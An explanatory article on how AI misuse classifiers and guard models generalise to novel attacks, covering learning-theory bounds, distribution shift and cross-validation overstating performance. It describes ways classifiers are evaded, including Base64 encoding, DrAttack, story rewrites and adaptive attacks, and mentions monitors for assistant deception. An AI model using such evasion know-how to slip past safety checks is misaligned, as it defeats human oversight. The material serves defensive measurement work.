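# How learned classifiers generalise to novel misuse and out-of-distribution inputs

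## What does it mean for a misuse classifier to generalise?

A misuse classifier is a model trained to score how likely an input or a whole exchange is to be misuse. Spam filters and malware scanners are older examples. AI companies now run similar classifiers alongside their language models to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking, as well as prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. Developers build a classifier by collecting examples, labelling each one as misuse or benign, and adjusting a model until its scores agree with the labels.

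A classifier generalises if it is right about inputs that were not in its training data. This definition is loose because it covers both another spam message from last week's batch and a kind of attack nobody had thought of when the developers collected their examples. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source and process as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a source or process the training data did not cover. Success on in-distribution inputs is weak evidence that a classifier will succeed on out-of-distribution ones.

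### From request to verdict

Take the request "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", an example of a cyber attack prompt from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. (SQL injection is a way of slipping commands into a website's database.) Google's model Gemini splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. The classifier takes these lists from one layer in the middle of the model. They are its features, meaning the numbers it computes with. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations x by a list of learned weights w, averages the results over the n tokens, adds a learned offset b and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

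score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·x + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The system flags a request if its score is above a threshold. Choosing the threshold is a product decision as much as a statistical one. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. False alarms on hard negatives, which are benign requests that closely resemble misuse, counted least. They thought it acceptable to occasionally flag a hard negative, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

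Deployed safeguards differ in what they check and in what happens after a flag. When a biology classifier flags a request to Anthropic's model Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's safeguards block some unsafe outputs in real time and also look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which no single message would reveal.

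### Four designs

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It receives a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and returns a label. *ExpGuard* (2026) includes a guard-model prompt that lists thirteen categories, from violence to misinformation, and allows only "safe" or "unsafe" as the answer. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial", and was trained on more than 1.19 million samples.

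The classifier in the SQL example is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model. Probes are attractive because the language model computes these activations anyway when it answers, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model do the classifying.

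Developers nonetheless often use a language model as the classifier, prompting a general model without training it further. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 this way, using a fixed prompt to detect prompt injections in 18,350 test pages. Because the developer supplies no labelled examples, it is harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to such a classifier. The two designs can also be combined in a cascade, where a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error this way than with either part alone while using Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time, though their error bars are wide.

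The fourth design, the tree ensemble, is older and combines many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about features. A random forest averages the outputs of trees that were each trained on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Trees need a fixed list of features for every input. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) uses hand-built features, which are up to 1,000 word frequencies, adjusted so that words common to all texts count for less. The features can also be a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into 384 such numbers and passes them to a tree ensemble or another light classifier,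 and the whole process takes about 38 milliseconds.

It is unclear whether tree-based classifiers work well on embeddings. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, found that random forests did much better than logistic regression, which uses the same weighted sum and squashing as the SQL example. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that logistic regression did better than random forests at sorting Arabic prompts into seven categories.

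### How to count the errors

Developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. They use training data to set the weights, validation data to choose settings such as the threshold, and test data only at the end. How they divide the examples affects what the test measures. Ayub and Majumdar pooled 467,057 prompts and set aside a random fifth for testing, so their test measured performance on prompts from the same pool as the training data. Kramár and colleagues drew their everyday traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. They also used only non-coding requests for validation and only coding requests for the test.

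The basic measures all come from a table of four counts. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts. For every 1,000 texts, Alibaba's Qwen Guard produced roughly these results (rounding brings the sum to 1,001):

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 460 | 88 |
| Safe texts | 209 | 244 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of misuse that the classifier flags, here 460 out of 548, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 209 out of 453, or 46%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 460 out of 669, or 69%. Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common misuse is in the data. Qwen Guard had the highest recall of the 14. GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's open model and five times the size, flagged 25% of the unsafe texts and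 21% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random. However, all the safe texts came from a single dataset that used an automatic toxicity score to decide what was safe, so this result may not be a fair measure of the model.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A classifier with a perfect ordering may still not be useful. If every benign request scores 0.05, every attack of some new kind scores 0.1, and the threshold is 0.25, then the AUC is 1 but recall is zero because the classifier flags none of the attacks.

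### The assumption behind a test score

A test score predicts future performance only if the training examples, test examples and future inputs are all drawn independently from the same distribution. "The same distribution" means that the probability of each pair of input and label is the same for all three and does not change over time. "Independently" means that no draw influences another. If both conditions hold, the error rate on test data estimates the future error rate, and the estimate improves as the test set grows.

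Misuse data often fit poorly with the assumption that examples are independent and come from the same distribution. Attackers copy templates from one another, so a thousand prompts may contain only a few dozen ideas, and next month's attackers draw from a different distribution. Any difference between the distribution of a classifier's training data and that of the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. The probability of an input x with label y factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), so we can distinguish changes in which inputs appear, P(x), from changes in how inputs are labelled, P(y|x).

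The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while the correct labels stay the same. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, created a clear example by machine-translating safe conversations into Swahili. The translated conversations are still harmless but look nothing like the training data.

The share of misuse can also change, which is a shift in P(y). Attacks make up 47% of the 18-dataset benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) and 24% of Ayub and Majumdar's, but they might be one in many thousands of requests to an office assistant. If attacks and benign requests each look the same as before, recall and the false positive rate don't change, but most flags may now be false alarms. An ambiguous request is also more likely to be innocent in such traffic, so this shift changes P(y|x) too,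 and the kinds of shift are not perfectly separate.

In the remaining case, the meaning of the label changes, so P(y|x) itself shifts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow many benign uses, retrained the classifier, and found that about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. Anthropic attributes the drop to both the new rules and the new classifier's finer discrimination. Under the new rules, a user's question about a lab result has a different correct label even though the question hasn't changed.

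Changing the definition of "unsafe" can substantially change a classifier's measured precision and recall, even when the model and the texts stay the same. Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score above which a text counts as unsafe from 0.3 to 0.7, which reduced the unsafe share of their benchmark from 91% to 25%. Qwen Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92%, while its precision fell from 97% to 34%.

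### Degrees of novelty

"New misuse" can mean anything from a rephrased request to a violation of a rule that did not exist last year. Rephrasing is the mildest of these changes, but even it can reverse a classification. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous part of harmful questions with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 21% of one set of these harmless questions as benign, but 98% after GPT-4o rephrased them.

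A new form of attack keeps the harmful aim but disguises it with an unfamiliar technique. Base64, for example, encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Ahmed and colleagues explain that encoded prompts look benign once the embedding model has processed them, so their system decodes the text before scoring it. The system caught every Base64 prompt at its default threshold of 0.25. They had to lower the threshold to 0.03 for DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and reassembles it inside a harmless template, and this caused more false alarms.

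A new category of harm is further from the training data. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, including deception about tool use and extreme sycophancy, and then tested whether the models could detect them. Average recall was 39% with the threshold set so that few safe conversations were flagged. Most of the seven are misconduct by the assistant rather than the user, so the result applies to misuse only by analogy, although in both cases the classifier must label a conversation unlike those it was trained on.

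The greatest degree of generalisation is to a new definition of misuse. For example, a bank may forbid its chatbot to discuss investments, a topic that a general guard model learned to label as safe. Guard models receive the policy as part of their prompt, so the bank should in principle be able to paste in its own. But in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned guard models still overfit the policies in their training data, meaning that they learned peculiarities of those policies that do not hold for others.

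The degrees are ordered by how much of the old labelling still applies, which may not match how difficult they are. For example, a classifier that copes well with a new category of harm in plain English could still fail on text in a crude encoding.

### Passive shift and adaptive attackers

All of this can happen without anyone trying to defeat the classifier. A product launches in another country, users start pasting in longer documents, or slang changes. Such passive shift isn't targeted at the classifier's weaknesses, so the average error rate on a sample of the new inputs is a fair summary of how well the classifier handles them.

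An adaptive attacker changes their inputs in response to what the classifier flags, so the average detection rate is the wrong summary. If a classifier catches 99% of attack prompts, the attacker looks for one it misses and reuses it. Fomin therefore distinguishes static shift, which can be measured by testing on whole unseen datasets, from the worst case, which only a determined opponent can measure. He cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

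Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their main probe missed 9% of short, plainly worded cyber attacks, and 42% after Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack as part of a story. Gemini made only one attempt per prompt, with no feedback from the classifier, so a patient human might do better, although an earlier, iterative version of the procedure brought no significant gain. Attackers learn something from every refusal, so developers also try to make it expensive to search for an attack that works. Anthropic, for example, charges for requests that certain of its classifiers block before the model has produced any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

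A classifier can score almost perfectly on test data and still miss most unfamiliar misuse, even when no one is adapting their requests to evade it. The probes that Wang and colleagues trained were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from familiar datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar ones.

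## What does success on past examples guarantee about new ones?

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what models can learn from limited data, provides guarantees about a classifier's performance on new inputs. The standard guarantees apply only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they don't cover most of what people mean by novel misuse. Some versions allow the distribution to change, but these depend on quantities that developers usually can't measure until they have collected and labelled the new misuse.

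### Empirical and true error

A classifier's empirical error is the share of a set of labelled examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new input wrong when that input is drawn from the same distribution as the examples. Developers can calculate the empirical error exactly, but they can only estimate the true error because they never see the whole distribution.

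A classifier's error on its training data usually underestimates its true error, which is its error on new inputs. For example, a classifier that memorises the attack prompts in its training data and flags only exact matches has zero training error. If half of all future inputs are attacks, and every attack has new wording, its true error is 50%. The gap between its true error and its training error measures how badly it has overfitted.

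Overfitting can happen even when a developer adjusts only the wording of a prompt. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used an automatic search to find prompts for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the search optimised for accuracy, it produced a long question about prejudice against groups with particular characteristics. With this prompt, the model misclassified 8.7% of the training examples and 14.1% of the test examples. The plainer prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a higher training error, 13.1%, but a lower test error, 11.2%. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the longer prompt is worse.

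### A guarantee for a finite set of candidates

Suppose a developer fixes a list of H candidate classifiers before looking at the data, then chooses among them. For any single candidate, the probability that its empirical error on n examples differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws.

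But the developer will pick the candidate with the best score, and if there are many candidates, one of them may have scored well by luck. The probability that at least one of the H scores is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities, 2He^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, all H candidates satisfy

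|true error − empirical error| ≤ √( (ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ln H is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7. With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most √(17.5 / 20,000), or about 3 percentage points. With 300 examples, it is at most about 17 points, so a classifier with a training error of 2% could have a true error as high as 19%.

Adding candidates raises the limit slowly, because the limit depends on H only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, going from a million candidates to a trillion raises it from 3 points to 4. But halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

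The same formula explains why developers save their test data until the end. If they test one finished classifier on fresh examples, H is 1, and the limit falls to 1.4 points for 10,000 examples and about 8 points for 300. If they test twenty classifiers and keep the best, H is 20 and the limit is higher.

However, n is the number of independent draws. If 10,000 attack prompts are all variations on 300 templates, n may be closer to 300, and 17 points a more realistic figure than 3.

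### Infinite classes and deep networks

Most classifiers have weights that can take any value, so there are infinitely many candidates and ln H is infinite. The usual replacement for ln H is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which measures the capacity of a family of classifiers. A family "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them as misuse or benign, some classifier in the family produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter.

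For example, a family of classifiers might flag every input whose score is above some threshold, with the scores fixed and only the threshold varying. This family can label any one input either way, but given two inputs, it can't flag the one with the lower score and pass the other, so its VC dimension is 1. Classifiers that flag an input when a weighted sum of its k features plus an offset is positive have VC dimension k + 1. On the 384-number embeddings that Reflex-Guard uses, this family would have VC dimension 385. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't always indicate the VC dimension, however. The family that flags a number x whenever sin(θx) is positive has only one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite.

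If a family of classifiers has VC dimension V, the gap between empirical and true error after training on n examples is at most of order √(V/n). If V is infinite, no number of examples guarantees a small gap for every distribution. This is because when a family can shatter a set of inputs, learning the labels of half the set leaves every labelling of the other half possible.

Modern language models have so many weights that these limits become meaningless. Computers store each weight in a limited number of bits, so the number of candidates is finite and the finite formula can give a rough estimate. With 385 weights of 16 bits each, ln H is about 4,270. For a training set of about 374,000 prompts, the size that Ayub and Majumdar used, the gap is at most 8 percentage points. A guard model with a billion such weights has an ln H of about 11 billion. Even with the 1.19 million training samples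 of Qwen3Guard, the formula only limits the gap to 6,800 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100% anyway. The VC dimension does not help either, since *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) describes VC bounds for deep networks as either vacuous or intractable to compute.

These bounds are loose because they must hold for every classifier in the family and every possible distribution, including combinations that never occur in practice. Large networks often generalise well even though they are large enough to memorise their training data. Test error can even fall as a model grows beyond the size needed to memorise the data, a pattern known as double descent.

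Researchers have found several ways to get tighter bounds. Madras and colleagues, for example, used a language model to assign each prompt a probability P, rather than treating all possible prompts as equally likely. In their bound, −ln P replaces ln H, so unlikely wordings incur a larger penalty. For "Is this hate speech?" −ln P was 17.4, equivalent to choosing among about 36 million equally likely prompts, and the true error was at most 47% with 90% confidence. The long prompt had a −ln P of 83 and a vacuous bound of 163%. The 47% limit is far above the measured test error of 11%, and Madras and colleagues concede that it is probably too high to be useful, but they needed only 150 to 300 examples to obtain it.

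For whole networks, a common method is to compress the network until it has a short description and then bound the compressed version's error. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with the first such results for models the size of LLaMA2, but points out that these bounds apply to the modified networks, not the originals. Bazinet and colleagues instead leave the network as it is, train a simpler surrogate model that has a tight bound, and count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled inputs. The network's true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the disagreement rate, plus a margin for sampling error. They tested this on networks including GPT-2, using Amazon reviews. Their method still requires the unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data, so a tighter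 bound of this kind would not help a developer who is worried about new attacks.

### When new inputs come from a different distribution

Hoeffding's inequality compares an average with its expected value. As a developer collects more examples from last year's traffic, their average error approaches the classifier's error on that traffic, which may differ from its error on new traffic. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) therefore notes that neither the inequality nor the standard bound based on it holds when a classifier moves from one distribution to another.

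Low error on the old distribution does not guarantee low error on kinds of input missing from it. Suppose the old distribution contains no Base64 text, and two copies of a classifier with a 1% error differ only in that one flags all Base64 text and the other flags none. Both copies have a 1% error on the old distribution, so no amount of data from it can distinguish them, but the first catches every Base64 attack and the second misses every one. The poor recall of Wang and colleagues' probes on unfamiliar datasets is therefore consistent with learning theory.

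Any guarantee about a new distribution must assume some relationship between it and the old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known guarantee of this type. One of their motivating examples is a spam filter that learned from one group of users' email and must now work for someone else. They proved that for every classifier in a family,

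error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + ½D + λ

D is a divergence, which measures how much difference between the two distributions this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones. D is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of error on old inputs and error on new inputs that any single classifier in the family achieves.

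To prove the bound, let h be the developer's classifier and h* the one that achieves λ. On new inputs, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement is at most ½D higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors on those inputs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

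The developer can estimate D without labels by taking equal numbers of old and new inputs and training a model from the same family to tell them apart. A model that identifies which dataset a prompt came from also works. If the model's error rate is e, then D is approximately 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the model does no better than chance (e = 0.5).

Suppose the separating model is wrong only 5% of the time. Then D is approximately 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8, and half of that is 0.9. Adding the old error and λ brings the bound above 90%, whereas flipping a coin gives an error of 50%. The bound can guarantee an error below 10% only if the separating model is wrong more than 45% of the time, which means that old and new inputs must be almost indistinguishable. Even that would not be sufficient, because this estimate is only a lower limit on D.

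### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A bound above 90% is only an upper limit, so the classifier's true error could be anywhere below it. Suppose a new version of an app adds the same greeting to the start of every request. A model can now separate old requests from new ones perfectly, and D is close to 2, but a misuse classifier that gives the greeting no weight is exactly as accurate as before. D reflects the worst effect that the differences between old and new requests could have on any pair of classifiers in the family, but the classifier in use may ignore those differences.

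The divergence can still be useful for comparisons. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews of products such as books and DVDs, then tested them on clothing reviews. The estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was by itself well above one half, so they do not treat the bound as a numerical estimate of the error. But classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory suggests.

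They ignored λ in this experiment, which is reasonable for product reviews. Words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a deep fryer as for a novel, so one classifier can probably do well on both. This is less clear for misuse. If a company rewrites its rules and reverses the correct label for a tenth of all inputs, every classifier's old and new errors add up to at least 10%, even if the inputs have not changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that making old and new data look more alike may not be enough, since there may be no classifier that does well on both.

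Developers can't estimate λ without labelled examples of the novel misuse, because λ includes the error on new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that with enough labelled data from the new domain there would be no need to adapt an old classifier. They calculated that, for a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a divergence similar to that of the review data, giving the old data no weight minimises their bound once there are about 3,130 labelled new examples. That number is only a rough guide because the bound is loose. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the old and new labelling rules, which is easier to interpret but also can't be measured without labels for new inputs.

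A small λ does not guarantee success either. In the Base64 example, λ is close to zero if some classifier handles both plain and encoded text well. But the old data cannot distinguish that classifier from the copy that lets every encoded attack through.

### Reweighting old examples

The prospects are better if only the mix of inputs changes, while the correct label for each input stays the same. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed giving each training example x a weight equal to how much more common it is in the new distribution than in the old:

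w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The developer then minimises the weighted training error, (1/n) Σ w(x)·error(x), where error(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. This method, called importance weighting, works because averaging over the old distribution multiplies each term by p_old(x), which cancels the denominator of w(x) and leaves the average error over the new distribution.

Suppose long prompts make up 10% of the training data but 40% of the traffic after a product launch. Each long prompt gets a weight of 4 and each short one a weight of 2/3. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of long prompts and 2% of short ones, its unweighted error is 3.8% and its weighted error is 9.2%, which is the correct figure for the new traffic. In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, for example from the output of a model that distinguishes old inputs from new ones.

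The cancellation requires p_old(x) to be greater than zero wherever p_new(x) is. The old distribution must cover every kind of input that the new one can produce, which is called overlapping support. If a kind of attack has probability zero in the old distribution, computing its weight means dividing by zero, and there are no examples to apply the weight to. For example, if the old data contains only plain-English prompts, a classifier can't learn anything about Base64 from reweighting them.

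The method becomes unreliable well before the overlap disappears. Suppose a kind of attack makes up one in 10,000 training examples but a tenth of future inputs, so each example of it gets a weight of 1,000. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about one such attack, and roughly a tenth of the weighted error will depend on whether the classifier gets that example right. The training set also has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the weighted error leaves out this kind of attack.

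Theorists can still derive bounds when the overlap is incomplete, but only by adding assumptions. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes one such bound, which assumes that the classifier makes few errors in the part of the new distribution where the old data are uninformative. For novel misuse, the developer is trying to find out whether that assumption holds.

Whether two distributions overlap also depends on how the developer represents the inputs. A decoding step like the one Ahmed and colleagues use turns Base64 back into ordinary English, which the training data cover. However, developers can add such a step only for encodings they already know about.

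## Why does cross-validation overstate performance on new misuse?

Cross-validation is the usual way to estimate how a classifier will perform on inputs it has not seen. The developer trains on part of a dataset, tests on the rest, and repeats this with different parts set aside. Because the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, the result estimates performance on more data of the same kind, and it tends to overstate performance on new misuse. Fomin compared cross-validation results with performance on new misuse for detectors of attack prompts, and the cross-validation AUC was at least 8 points higher on every language model he tried.

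### The k-fold procedure

In k-fold cross-validation, a developer with n labelled examples does the following:

1. Shuffle the examples and divide them at random into k equal parts, called folds.
2. Set aside one fold, train a classifier on the other k − 1, and record which examples in the set-aside fold it gets wrong.
3. Repeat step 2 until every fold has been the test fold once.
4. Average the n results.

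With 10,000 prompts and k = 10, cross-validation produces ten classifiers, each trained on 9,000 prompts and tested on the remaining 1,000. Every prompt is used for testing exactly once, whereas a single split would use most of them only for training. The developer then usually trains a final classifier on all 10,000 prompts and deploys that one, which leaves no examples to test it on.

In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed that the cross-validation average is closer to the training method's average error across datasets of the same size, drawn from the same distribution, than to the error of the final classifier. Some datasets happen to produce a better classifier than others, and cross-validation gives little information about whether the one used did.

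They proved this for a linear model fitted by least squares, where the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the inputs are fixed. A developer would learn just as much about their own model by cross-validating a different dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn labels. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate and the true error were only weakly correlated.

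### Why the usual confidence intervals are too narrow

Developers often attach a confidence interval to the average. The simple method takes the standard deviation of the n recorded errors, divides by √n to get a standard error, and builds the interval from that. This would be correct if the n errors were independent, but the same classifier scores every example in a fold, and with ten folds any two of the classifiers share eight-ninths of their training data. If the shared data are misleading, many errors go up together. The true variance of the average is

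variance = a₁/n + a₂·(n/k − 1)/n + a₃·(n − n/k)/n

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. The simple method keeps only the first term. Since a₂ and a₃ are typically positive, it underestimates the variance.

Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Cross-validation confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to be accurate. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation does not contain enough information for an unbiased estimate of its own variance, so no formula can fully correct the intervals afterwards.

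Their alternative, nested cross-validation, sets aside one fold, runs ordinary cross-validation on the others, and compares that estimate with the error on the fold set aside. This is repeated over many random splits. The average squared difference, minus the part due to sampling noise in the set-aside fold, estimates how far cross-validation tends to be from the true error. The resulting intervals contained the true error at a rate much closer to the stated one, but the method needs about 1,000 times as many model fits. That took ten seconds for a small logistic regression but would be impractical for a guard model with billions of weights.

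### What more data cannot fix

These faults affect estimates of uncertainty about performance on the training distribution, and they shrink as the dataset grows. In a linear regression with 20 features, for example, the simple intervals were poor for small samples but acceptable by about 400 examples. But Bates and colleagues assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. If future attacks come from a different one, adding more of the old data narrows the interval around the classifier's performance on the old distribution, which may differ from its performance on the new attacks.

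Cross-validation also overstates performance when attack prompts share templates. In the earlier example, 10,000 prompts were built on 300 templates, about 33 per template. If these prompts are assigned at random to five folds, the probability that no training prompt shares a given test prompt's template is about 0.2³², which is effectively zero. The test therefore measures whether the classifier recognises templates it has already seen.

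A grouped split avoids this by keeping related examples in the same fold. The developer has to know which examples are related. Identifying prompts built from the same template may take some work, but grouping prompts by their source dataset is much easier.

### Leaving out whole datasets

In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) cross-validation, each fold is an entire dataset. Image recognition researchers had long used the same idea under the name leave-one-domain-out, and Fomin applied it to attack prompts. He combined 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and questions. Two of the datasets used the same password game, so he merged them, leaving 17 folds. He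 ran every prompt through a language model, took the activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them.

| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. Even the 8.4-point gap for Llama means 22 times as many ranking errors. At an AUC of 0.996, the probe puts 4 in every 1,000 pairs of attack and benign prompts in the wrong order, and at 0.912 it puts 88 in the wrong order.

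A conventional test set would not have revealed the problem. Six of the datasets come with separate official test examples, and the Llama probe's AUC on these was 0.997. The table below compares its accuracy on those examples with its accuracy on each dataset when Fomin left that whole dataset out of training.

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test examples | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
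| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset has only 116 official test examples, so the small gaps between the columns are not very informative. The large gaps are too big to come from sampling differences alone.

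### Recognising the source

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, and these eleven supply 61% of the examples. A classifier that has learned to recognise Enron emails can label them all benign without checking for an attack, and it can label everything that resembles the password game as misuse. Fomin's dataset sizes imply that a classifier that always gave the most common label for a prompt's source would be right about 90% of the time. Under LODO, recognising the training sources this way doesn't help, because every test prompt comes from a new source.

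A prompt's source dataset is easy to identify. Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, where nearly all the numbers are zero and each ideally corresponds to one concept. With the original activations, accuracy was 89.1%.

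This shows that a misuse classifier could rely on the source, but not that it does. Fomin also looked at five datasets that contain a real mixture of attacks and benign prompts, where the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points. He takes this as evidence that single-class datasets are not the main cause of the gap. Even within a mixed dataset, attacks may share quirks of wording or format that don't appear in attacks from elsewhere.

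To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin measured how much of a feature's weight survives when he leaves out each dataset in turn:

retention = the smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 10 in the full classifier and 2 when the Enron emails are missing, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The count depends a good deal on the cutoff, and on Llama it ranges from 7 at a cutoff of 0.3 to 28 at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on benign prompts, so a developer who compared only those rates would have judged them useful signs of an attack.

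However, removing all 14 shortcuts barely changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Low retention may also be a poor sign of harm, because when two features are correlated, a small change in the training data can move weight from one to the other while the classifier's predictions stay almost the same.

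### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin then tried seven standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its training data, using Llama for the first six and Gemma for the last.

| Method | Change in average LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise internal features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
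| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give misuse and benign examples equal weight | −0.1 to 0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes near to closing the gap, although Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings. The second method is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions instead lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. The average also combines large gains and losses. Recall rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. If information about the source and about harm overlaps in this way, no method that removes whole directions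 can delete the first without damaging the second.

### How much of the gap is real?

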